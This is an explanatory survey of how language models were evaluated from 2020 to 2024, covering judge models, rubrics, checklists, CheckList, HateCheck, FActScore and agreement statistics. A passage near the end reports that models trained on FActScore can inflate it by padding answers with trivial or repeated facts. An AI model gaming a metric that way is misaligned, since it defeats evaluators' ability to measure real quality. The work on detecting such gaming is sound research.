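# From single-score judging to checklist evaluation of language models, 2020–2024

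## What do a single score, a rubric and a checklist ask of a judge?

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of language models. Developers use one to check whether a new version of a chatbot answers better than the old one when there are too many answers for people to read. The simplest method is single-score judging, also called holistic judging, in which the judge gives one overall grade or names one preferred answer. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers developed several ways to divide that judgment into parts. Some had the judge score separate criteria with a rubric, a written description of what earns each score. Others replaced the score with a checklist, a list of narrow questions that the judge usually answers yes or no.

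### Why judge models took over around 2023

Before judge models, researchers got quick automatic scores by comparing the words of an output with those of a reference text written by a person. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. ROUGE-L, common for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. These metrics work tolerably when there are few correct answers, but badly in conversation. A correct reply in new wording may share almost no words with the reference, while "The shop is not open on Sunday" shares all but one of its words with "The shop is open on Sunday" and means the opposite.

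Studies had found evidence against word counting well before 2023. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) found that removing punctuation and common function words from replies weakened BLEU's correlation with human judgments, which suggests that the metric is sensitive to features unrelated to meaning. In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) reviewed 284 correlations from 34 papers and concluded that they support using BLEU for diagnosing translation systems, but not for other tasks or for grading individual texts. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that higher BLEU and ROUGE-L scores were associated with lower human ratings of open-ended conversation.

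The alternative to a model judge was paid human raters, who are slow, expensive and hard to hire again. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, gave language models the same instructions and questions as three English teachers. Having a teacher rate 200 stories cost $140, while the best model they could query automatically cost less than $5. The human ratings took over a week to collect, and the model's took a few hours. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, put the price of 1,000 model judgments at $6, a fiftieth of what crowdworkers cost. They also found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human raters on 65% of comparisons, while the raters agreed with each other on 66%.

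### One notice, graded four ways

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a notice of at most 50 words, telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12 and suggesting one way to prepare. The chatbot produces this:

> Dear tenants, the water will be off on Thursday from 9 to 12 for essential repairs. We suggest filling a few jugs beforehand. We apologize for the inconvenience.

The notice is polite and well organized, but it is useless because it gives the wrong day. It also mentions repairs that the landlord never did. The notice and the grades below are invented, but a judge could plausibly give any of these grades.

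**Direct scoring** rates one response on a scale without comparing it to another. The best-known prompt for it comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It tells the judge to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", explain itself briefly, and then rate the response from 1 to 10. If the notice gets a 7, the developer can average that score with thousands of others and track the average from week to week, which is the format's main appeal. But a notice with the right day and a rude tone might also get a 7, and the developer couldn't tell the two apart from the score alone. The judge's explanation may not mention the day. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their discussion, noting that they had combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single metric.

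In **pairwise comparison**, the judge sees two responses and decides which is better, or whether they tie. Suppose the rival response is "Water off Tuesday, 9 to 12. Fill a jug beforehand." A careful judge prefers it, and the developer learns which of two models did better on this prompt. The developer doesn't learn how much better the rival is, why it won, or whether it is good enough to send. If both notices gave the wrong day, one of them could still win. The number of pairings also grows quickly as models are added, from 15 per prompt for six models to 190 for twenty.

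Comparing answers, though, is a very good way to rank them by quality. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes an experiment in which attorneys' pairwise judgments recovered the intended order of quality almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely recovered it. The review cautions that the experimenters had produced the quality levels by prompting, so every aspect of an answer got better or worse together. Real answers tend to be good in some respects and bad in others, and a rubric can record those differences.

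**A rubric** fixes one criterion and describes the levels. For faithfulness to the landlord's request it might read:

- 5: every detail matches the request, with no additions
- 4: every requested detail is right, with a harmless addition
- 3: a minor detail is wrong
- 2: one detail that tenants need in order to prepare is wrong
- 1: several such details are wrong

The notice gets a 2, so the developer knows it has a serious faithfulness problem. The developer still has to read the notice to find out which detail is wrong. The criterion doesn't cover tone, length or the usefulness of the suggestion, and each would need its own rubric. The judge must also decide whether a detail is minor or necessary.

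**A checklist** moves most of that deciding to whoever writes the questions. The one below is instance-specific, meaning that its author wrote it for this prompt and no other:

1. Does the notice give the day as Tuesday? No.
2. Does it give the hours as 9 to 12? Yes.
3. Does it suggest a way to prepare? Yes.
4. Is it 50 words or shorter? Yes.

With the checklist, the developer sees the exact fault without reading the notice. The total is less informative, because three out of four looks respectable and a usable notice of 53 words would get the same score. The invented repairs go unnoticed because no question covers them.

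Separate answers also show where the judge goes wrong. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had one judge check short science answers against ten-item checklists whose correct verdicts were known in advance. The judge accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist questions produced 25 of its 85 errors, so those five would be the first to rewrite.

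### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable when repeating it, with the same judge or a different one, gives the same result. It is valid when it captures the quality that the developer wanted to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links random error to lower reliability and systematic error to lower validity. A judge that gives the landlord's notice a 7 on all fifty attempts is highly reliable, but the 7 is not valid if the developer wanted to measure whether tenants have water on the day.

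Real judges can also be consistent but biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested judges for repeatability and for position bias, a judge's tendency to favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. The most repeatable judge, the small model Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself but had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges they audited.

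Validity is much harder to establish. Researchers usually rely on meta-evaluation, which tests an evaluation method by comparing its verdicts with people's. This assumes that the people measured the right thing and that the judge was asked to measure the same thing. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how researchers had used SummEval, a popular set of summaries with human ratings. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 with five summaries in front of them. Later studies had judges score fluency from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or choose between two summaries, sometimes with a different definition of fluency or no definition. A high correlation in such a study is encouraging, but it is not clear what the correlation shows.

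### Reading the numbers

Most meta-evaluations report how well a judge's scores correlate with people's, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfect). If people score four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, a judge that gives the same scores has a correlation of 1, and a judge that gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 has a correlation of −1.

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If the reference scores for four responses are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives 1, 2, 3 and 10, Pearson is 0.89 because the points no longer lie on a straight line. *Spearman correlation* compares ranks instead of scores, so it is still 1 because the order is the same. *Kendall correlation*, or Kendall's tau, is the share of response pairs that the judge orders correctly minus the share it reverses. If the judge swaps the two middle responses, five of the six pairs are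 in the right order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman is 0.8 for the same swap, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

None of the three requires the judge to give the same scores as people. A judge that answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlates perfectly with the people above but never gives the same score. Chiang and Lee chose Kendall's tau because they wanted to know whether the model also gave higher ratings to stories that teachers rated higher. For human-written stories, tau was 0.38 on relevance to the prompt and only 0.14 on grammar.

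A judge can be good enough to pick the better of two models and still be a poor guide to any one answer, because errors on single responses partly cancel in an average. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, GPT-4 matched people on about two thirds of individual comparisons, but when a pool of simulated judges ranked whole training methods, their ranking correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking.

*Percentage agreement* is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It flatters raters who mostly give the same answer anyway, and *kappa* corrects for that:

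kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a person and a judge each check 100 notices for the right day. Both answer yes for 85 notices and no for 5. They disagree on the other 10, with each answering yes to five of them, so they agree 90% of the time. Each answered yes 90 times, and two raters answering at random at that rate would both say yes in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both say no in 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If half the notices had been wrong and the raters had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.80.

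A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) uses the common labels of fair for 0.2 to 0.4, moderate for 0.4 to 0.6, and substantial for anything higher. When its judges had the correct answer, they agreed with each other 79.1% of the time, but their average kappa was 0.419, at the low end of moderate.

The most quoted figure in this field comes from Zheng and colleagues, who reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, as often as the experts agreed with each other. That claim rests on 85% agreement on the first turn of each conversation, counting only comparisons in which neither GPT-4 nor the expert called a tie, so a coin flip would score 50%. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, against a chance level of 33%, and the experts agreed with each other 63% of the time.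 Correcting for chance gives roughly 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. GPT-4 seems to agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, though that may not be a high standard.

Comparing percentage agreement with kappa can also mislead. Norman and colleagues found gaps of 34 to 41 points between the two on Zheng's data and attributed them to chance agreement. But much of the gap probably arises because their percentages leave out the comparisons that people called ties. With a chance level of one third, their best judge's 85% would give a kappa of about 0.77, but they report 0.51.

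### The main works, 2020 to 2024

Three years before judge models were common, people were already writing behavioral checklists to test language models directly. Work on rubrics and work on yes-or-no questions later overlapped, so the methods did not develop in order from scores to checklists. The dates below are for first release; several of these works appeared at a conference a year or so later.

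- May 2020: CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, tests models one capability at a time, as software engineers test programs.
- March 2023: G-Eval, by Liu and colleagues, has GPT-4 work through written evaluation steps before it scores a criterion.
- May 2023: Chiang and Lee put the questions written for human raters to language models.
- May 2023: Dubois and colleagues release AlpacaFarm, which uses judge models in place of paid raters.
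- May 2023: FActScore, by Min and colleagues, splits a long text into single facts and checks each one.
- June 2023: Zheng and colleagues release MT-Bench and document several biases of single-score judges.
- July 2023: FLASK, by Ye and colleagues, scores responses on twelve separate skills.
- October 2023: Prometheus, by Kim and colleagues, is an open model trained to grade by whatever rubric the user supplies.
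- January 2024: InFoBench, by Qin and colleagues, breaks each instruction into yes-or-no questions.
- March 2024: CheckEval, by Lee and colleagues, turns broad criteria into checklists.
- May 2024: Prometheus 2, by Kim and colleagues, adds pairwise comparison to rubric grading.
- October 2024: TICK, by Cook and colleagues, has a language model write a checklist for each instruction.

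## What did behavioral checklists test in 2020?

In 2020, most commercial language models did one narrow job. A sentiment model, for example, labeled a customer's tweet positive, negative or neutral. Developers typically set aside part of their labeled data before training and reported the share of those labels the finished model got right. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) argued that this accuracy figure often overstates how well a model works. It proposed an alternative, CheckList, which gives developers a table of failure rates on narrow tests.

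Held-out data tends to share the quirks of the training data. Suppose nearly every movie review that contains "not" is negative. A model can learn that "not" means a bad review, score well on held-out reviews, and then label "The food is not poor" as a complaint. An average score over thousands of reviews also gives developers little idea of where the model fails or what to fix.

The remedy was behavioral testing, a method from software engineering that is also called black-box testing. A tester gives a program inputs and checks the outputs without looking at how the program works inside. This suits commercial models because outsiders usually can't see their internals or training data. Ribeiro and colleagues' paper on this approach won the award for best overall paper at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference in the field.

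### Capabilities and test types

A tester who uses CheckList fills in a table whose rows are linguistic capabilities. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten to start with:

- vocabulary
- taxonomy, such as synonyms and antonyms
- robustness to typos and irrelevant changes
- named entities, such as people and places
- fairness
- the order of events in time
- negation
- coreference, or working out whom "she" refers to
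- semantic roles, or who did what to whom
- logic

Testers should add others that matter for their own task. The columns are three types of test. One made-up tweet, "I didn't love the flight to Denver", can illustrate all three.

In a *minimum functionality test*, the tester writes short, easy examples of one behavior and gives each the correct label. "I didn't love the food" is negative, so a model that labels it positive fails the case. Because one sentence is little evidence, the tester turns it into a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and lists words for each slot. With two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two verbs ("love", "like") and three things ("food", "flight", "service"), the software generates 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences. If the model mislabels three of them, the tester records a failure rate of 25% in the table.

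In an *invariance test*, the tester changes something that shouldn't matter and expects the same prediction. For example, replacing Denver with Dallas in a passenger's comment shouldn't change the predicted sentiment. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

In a *directional expectation test*, the tester changes the input in a way that should move the prediction in a given direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. The case fails if the model's sentiment score rises by more than 0.1, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.25 still passes.

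Invariance and directional tests don't require anyone to label the original text, because the tester only compares two predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues could therefore run them on a large set of unlabeled tweets to airlines. However, a model can pass these tests while being wrong both times. For example, it passes an invariance test if it wrongly labels a tweet positive both before and after "Denver" is changed to "Dallas."

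Filling template slots by hand is slow, so the CheckList software uses RoBERTa, a language model that predicts missing words, to suggest words for them. For "I really ___ the flight", the suggestions include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester then sorts these into positive and negative lists, which determine the sentiment each test expects.

Part of the finished table for Google's commercial sentiment service looked like this:

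| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Named entities | 0.0% | 20.8% | n/a |
| Negation | 76.4% | n/a | n/a |

The middle row shows why several test types are useful. Google's model passed every simple case involving names, but about a fifth of its predictions changed when the testers swapped one location for another.

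### Failure rates on three tasks

For sentiment, Ribeiro and colleagues tested paid services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. They had trained the research models further on movie reviews, where BERT reached 92.7% accuracy on held-out data and RoBERTa 94.8%. These are some of the failure rates, in percent:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
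|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentiment words: "I despised that aircraft" | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Negated criticism: "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Change of mind: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
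| Different location, same sentiment expected | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Added insult, no rise in sentiment expected | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

The research models beat the commercial ones on almost every test that didn't call for a neutral label, even though they were trained on movie reviews and the companies advertised their services for social media. BERT failed 94.6% of neutral sentences like "The company is Australian", but the neutral tests weren't a fair comparison because BERT's training data had no neutral label.

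I find the negation results for the research models the most persuasive evidence against relying on held-out accuracy.

BERT was 91.5% accurate on the held-out reviews that contained a negation, so even a developer who checked those reviews separately would have seen nothing wrong. Real reviews probably contain enough other clues for a model to get the label right without understanding the negation, and the templates remove those clues.

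The failure rates don't measure how often customers run into errors, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose to publish tests with high failure rates, and some of their templates produce sentences that few passengers would write. One example is "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." All three commercial services failed at least 98% of the tests of that kind. Developers can use the tests to find a weakness, but they need data from real traffic to learn how much it matters.

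The second task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT and RoBERTa outperformed people on the standard benchmark, scoring 91.1% and 91.3%. Yet both wrongly treated pairs like "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" as duplicates in about 78% of cases. Both also sometimes changed their answer when the testers swapped the order of the two questions, BERT in 4.4% of cases and RoBERTa in 2.2%.

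BERT and RoBERTa had almost identical accuracy but different weaknesses. BERT failed every case that contrasted someone's life before becoming an agent with their life after, while RoBERTa failed none. RoBERTa did worse at telling "Is Jordan Perry an advisor?" from "Did Jordan Perry use to be an advisor?", failing 96.8% of such pairs compared with BERT's 61.8%.

A perfect result on one test can also be misleading. RoBERTa always distinguished becoming "a person who is not biased" from becoming "a biased person", which on its own would suggest that it handled negation correctly. But it failed 88.6% of the cases in which a negated antonym keeps the meaning, as with "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative". A model that treats any added "not" as a change of meaning would produce much the same results.

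For reading comprehension, a larger version of BERT answered questions by picking words out of a short passage. On SQuAD, a popular benchmark, it scored 93.2 out of 100 for how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. On CheckList's tests, it failed 67.5% of cases like "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is. Who is a writer?" It also failed every case that required it to match "he" or "she" to one of two named people.

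The templates also exposed a gender bias. When the passage said that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, the model wrongly picked the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. With the sexes reversed, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. For secretaries the bias ran the other way, and the model wrongly picked the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time.

Some of the failures are debatable. One test case told the model that Stephanie is an Indian accountant and asked for her job. The model answered "Indian accountant", which counted as an error because the expected answer was "accountant". Many readers would accept the longer answer, but the model failed 49.4% of such cases. A fixed expected answer makes grading automatic, but whoever writes it has to anticipate every acceptable reply.

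### Did CheckList help people find bugs?

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried the method with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service. The trial was demanding because the team already tested negation and emojis separately and added new examples to its benchmarks after fixing bugs. In a session of about five hours, the team proposed roughly 30 tests, and the researchers helped implement about 20 of them. Some covered things the researchers hadn't thought of, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and indirect complaints like "I wish it was good".

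The team found many bugs it hadn't known about and planned to fix them in the next version. Ribeiro and colleagues don't report the team's size or the number of bugs. There was also no comparison group, so the team might have found some of the same bugs in five hours of concentrated testing with outside help, even without CheckList.

Their second study did have a comparison group. They recruited 18 people with experience in language processing, 8 from industry and 10 from academia, and gave each of them two hours to test BERT on duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six got a list of capabilities with short descriptions, and six got the list plus the template tools. All wrote only minimum functionality tests. The averages per person were:

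| | Unaided | Capability list | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Participants with the full set of tools wrote more than twice as many tests as the unaided group and found almost three times as many bugs. A failure counted as a bug if the participant rated its severity at least 3 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant a bug worth investigating. Participants rating their own bugs could have inflated the counts, but a new person rated the same bugs and got nearly identical totals.

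Most of the gain came from the list alone, which raised the average from 2.2 bugs to 5.5. Adding the templates multiplied the number of cases per test by about 40 but raised the average by only 0.7 bugs, a difference that could easily be chance with six people in each group. Unaided participants had mostly tested vocabulary, synonyms and typos, so the list seems to have helped by reminding people what else could go wrong.

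### HateCheck and AdaTest

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to models that detect hate speech. Its 29 tests, with 3,728 cases in total, draw on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hateful content, and the other eleven cover harmless text that resembles it, such as "No Muslim deserves to die."

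Perspective, a moderation model from Google's Jigsaw unit, labeled 76.6% of all cases correctly but only 3.8% of these negated statements. A rival, SiftNinja, got 96.2% of them right because it labeled almost everything harmless, and it caught only 9.0% of the hateful cases. As with RoBERTa and negation, the result on one test has to be interpreted alongside the result on the opposite test.

Röttger and colleagues checked their expected labels more carefully than CheckList's creators had. Five trained annotators reviewed every test case, and the researchers dropped any case where fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with others from the same templates. They also left out hateful humor, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. These exclusions make the tests more trustworthy but remove some of the hardest decisions a moderator faces.

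The other follow-up, *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), aimed to reduce the effort of inventing tests. It introduced AdaTest, in which a language model proposes new tests similar to existing ones. The software runs them on the target model and shows the user those it fails or nearly fails. The user keeps the valid ones, and the language model uses these as examples for its next proposals.

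Ten experts used AdaTest and CheckList to test a sentiment model and a text-completion model, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Some of these failures were in areas where the original CheckList tests had found few or none in the same Microsoft sentiment model, with failure rates of 4% on clearly positive statements and 0% on negated positive ones. For example, the model labeled "I really like this place" neutral, even though it got "I really liked this place" right. A low failure rate on a template may only mean that the tester chose words that didn't expose the model's failures.

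### From testing models to judging text

Much of CheckList's design reappears in the checklists that judge models use. Its named capabilities resemble the separate criteria in those checklists, its test cases are narrow enough to pass or fail, and its results show developers a model's strengths and weaknesses.

The main difference is that CheckList's testers know the right answer, or the right relation between two answers, before they run the model, so a program can do the grading. That works when the answer is a label or a few words from a passage, but someone has to read the landlord's notice to decide whether it suggests a useful way to prepare. If a judge model reads it, a failed item may be the judge's mistake.

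The scores also mean different things. A 25% failure rate on a CheckList test means that a model got a quarter of many similar inputs wrong. One "no" among four questions about the landlord's notice is also 25%, but it comes from a single response, and the questions check different things, including the day, the hours and the word count. To learn whether a chatbot often gets days wrong, a developer would have to collect the answers to the question about the day across many notices.

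Invariance tests carry over more easily because they don't require a known correct answer. Researchers later measured position bias in judge models by swapping the two responses and checking whether the verdict changed, much as Ribeiro and colleagues had swapped the two Quora questions.

Despite these similarities, later judging methods seem to share CheckList's ideas more than they descend from it. CheckList's direct influence is easier to trace in research on testing. Röttger and colleagues name it as the main influence on HateCheck's structure, and *TAI3* (2025), which tests whether AI agents interpret their users' intentions correctly, cites CheckList, HateCheck and AdaTest. Among judging methods, CheckEval has the most similar name, but the first version of *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) credits 2023 work on fact-by-fact checking, such as FActScore, and does not cite CheckList.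 A later version credits CheckList in a footnote as the inspiration for its checklist concept.

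## How were texts already being checked piece by piece?

The fact-by-fact checking that Lee and colleagues credited in CheckEval is older than judge models. Researchers have split texts into small facts to compare automatic summaries since at least 2004, partly because people often disagree when they give a whole text one rating. By 2023, other groups had applied this method to biographies and a chatbot's behavior.

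### Summaries

Two good summaries of an article may include different facts, so a grader who compares a new summary with a single human one can mark it down for a reasonable choice of facts. The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, starts from several human summaries of the same article. Annotators list the facts in them, called content units, and weight each fact by the number of summaries that mention it. With four human summaries, a fact that appears in all of them has a weight of 4.

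A new summary's score is the total weight of the units it contains, divided by the highest total possible with that many units. Suppose it contains two units, with weights of 4 and 2. If no unit weighs more than 4 and at least two weigh exactly 4, the highest possible total is 8, so the summary scores 6/8, or 0.75.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, used a simpler version to build RoSE, a collection of about 22,000 graded summaries from 28 systems. They worked from one reference summary per article and gave every unit the same weight. They also wrote all the units themselves and called them atomic content units. For each sentence of the reference, they wrote down the main fact and then each further fact, with just enough context to make sense alone. Take an invented reference: "A burst pipe closed the Elm Street library on Monday, and staff moved 300 books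 to a school." Its units might be:

- The Elm Street library closed.
- The library closed on Monday.
- A burst pipe closed the library.
- Staff moved 300 books.
- Staff moved books to a school.

Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test then marked each unit as present or absent in a system's summary. The summary "A burst pipe closed the Elm Street library on Monday" contains three of the five units, so it scores 0.6. It would still score 0.6 if it added that the mayor had resigned, because no unit mentions the mayor.

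Longer summaries have more chances to match, so Liu and colleagues also calculated an adjusted score:

adjusted score = score × e^min(0, (1 − L)/α)

Here L is the length of the summary divided by the length of the reference, and α sets how harsh the penalty is. A summary no longer than the reference keeps its full score. The adjustment matters a lot. Summaries from a system called GSum averaged 78 words and matched 44.5% of units, while those from GLOBAL averaged 56 words and matched 36.4%. After the adjustment, the two systems scored 34.9 and 34.1.

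Liu and colleagues compared this method with overall ratings by having the same pool of workers rate summaries from 1 to 5 in three ways. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly.

| What the workers did | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Marked units as present or absent | 0.76 |
| Rated the summary without seeing the article | 0.35 |
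| Rated how well it covered the article's important points | 0.22 |
| Rated how similar it was to the reference | 0.27 |

The fairest comparison is between the first and last rows, since both depend on the reference, and the gap is still very large. Part of the gap arises because the researchers had already decided which facts counted when they wrote the units, which left the workers less to decide. Another team might have written different units. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this subjectivity, and also that raters can agree and be wrong.

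When giving overall ratings, many workers seem to have rated how much they liked the text and made little use of the article, which is a more worrying problem than disagreement. Across 12 systems, the ratings from workers who had the article correlated at 0.93 with the ratings from workers who didn't, and at 0.88 with the length of the summary.

Scores based on units are only as good as the reference. In a smaller comparison, workers who were given the article rated summaries by GPT-3, an OpenAI model, highest, at an average of 3.76 out of 5, and the reference summaries lowest, at 2.94. Yet GPT-3 matched only 27% of the units, the fewest of the four systems. Liu and colleagues suspect that general taste drove the ratings, and workers who weren't given the article did rank the texts in the same order. But if readers dislike the references, it isn't obvious that a summary should resemble them.

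Researchers have since automated both steps. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) trained one model on RoSE's human-written units to extract new ones, and another to match them. *PreSumm* (2025) predicts how well systems will summarize a document before they generate a summary, and it still uses the human scores as the correct answers.

### Biographies

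A reference summary is little help in checking a long answer to an open question, because the answer may contain dozens of true statements that the reference lacks. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) instead took the units to check from the answer itself. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages and set aside the refusals. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, split each sentence into atomic facts (short statements that each contain one piece of information), and human annotators corrected the splits. Fact-checkers then labeled each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request.

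The calculation has two steps:

score of a biography = supported facts / all facts in the biography

FActScore of a model = average score of the biographies it wrote

One sentence about the singer Ylona Garcia listed three television shows in which she had supposedly appeared. It produced eight facts, paraphrased here with their labels:

- Supported: Garcia has been on several television shows.
- Supported: Garcia has been on *ASAP*.
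- Supported: the name *ASAP* is short for "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party".
- Supported: *ASAP* is a television show.
- Not supported: Garcia has been on *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera*.
- Irrelevant: *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a television show.
- Not supported: Garcia has been on *Maalaala Mo Kaya*.
- Irrelevant: *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show.

The sentence on its own would score 4/8, or 50%. The annotators marked the last fact about each unsupported show as irrelevant because it only matters if she appeared in the show. Such facts still lower the score, including in the main results. PerplexityAI, a service that searches the web before answering, scored 71.5%, which Min and colleagues found surprisingly low. But 14.8% of its facts were labeled irrelevant, more than the 11.1% labeled not supported. Without the irrelevant facts, its score would be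 about 85%.

Checking a biography by hand cost $4, so Min and colleagues also built automatic checkers. These retrieve passages from the person's Wikipedia page and prompt a language model to label each fact true or false. One version uses a small Llama model and adds a second test, which hides the words of the fact one by one and measures how well a model that draws on the retrieved text can predict them. A fact must pass both tests. The other version uses ChatGPT without the second test.

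| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Declined to answer | 0.5% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| FActScore from people | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Estimate with Llama | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| Estimate with ChatGPT | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |

Min and colleagues report an error below 2 percentage points for the automatic version, but that figure uses the better checker for each system. The Llama version was 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI, and the ChatGPT version was 5.1 and 6.8 points too high for the other two systems. A developer with a new model wouldn't know in advance which to trust, so Min and colleagues recommend running both. Both versions ranked the three systems correctly.

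ChatGPT was better than the Llama version at checking single facts. On biographies written by ChatGPT, the ChatGPT checker had an F1 of 80.2 out of 100 and the Llama version 70.5. F1 is a standard measure that is high only if a checker finds most of the unsupported facts and raises few false alarms. But ChatGPT's mistakes were mostly accepting facts that Wikipedia didn't support, so they added up in the average. The Llama version made more mistakes, but they largely canceled out.

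The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. They hold fairly well for biographies, where two fact-checkers agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on the system. When they disagreed, the fact was often debatable. The actor Chadwick Boseman, for instance, produced one music video, and it is unclear whether that makes him a producer. "Not supported" also doesn't always mean false. When Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 unsupported facts about little-known people, they found support for three.

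FActScore measures precision (how much of what a model wrote is correct) but not recall (how much of what it should have written it included). One biography of Mary I of England was accurate but left out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A model can also raise its score by declining hard requests or writing less, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of requests declined and the number of facts per answer alongside the score.

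### Splitting and padding

Later critics found that the score depends on how the splitter divides the text. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was in fact an English mathematician and philosopher. If the splitter produces "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic", both statements are false and the sentence scores 0%. If it produces four statements, one for each occupation and one for his nationality, two are true and the sentence scores 50%.

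Wanner and colleagues ran several splitting methods on the biographies from Min and colleagues' study and got different FActScores for the same texts. They responded by splitting more finely, so that each statement gives one property of one thing or one relation between two things. To compare methods, they counted how many of each method's statements the original sentence supported. Their method averaged 42.3 supported statements per biography, FActScore's own method about 32, and the coarsest method 20.0. The count is a useful check against invented or missing statements, but it would also rise if a method repeated statements.

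Splitting claims more finely can also make checking worse. *CREDENCE* (2026) found that FActScore-style splitting often divides claims too far and drops words that show who made a claim or how sure they were. In one example, the claim is that a Facebook post says 11 photos are from the 1918 flu pandemic. That claim may be true even if the photos show something else, but a checker given only the part about the photos will check what they show rather than what the post says.

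A model can also inflate its FActScore with padding. *Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times gets a perfect score. It also reports that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily score above 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge. This is a serious problem for developers who train models to score well on FActScore, as some had begun to do.

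They responded by adding a filter between splitting and checking. It discards any statement that follows from another one it keeps, so paraphrases count once. It also weights each statement by how surprising it is, given facts that hold for almost anyone in a biography, such as "this person exists". The software then picks the set of statements with the highest total weight. This removes most of the reward for padding, but a biography containing only three accurate, informative facts can still score 100%.

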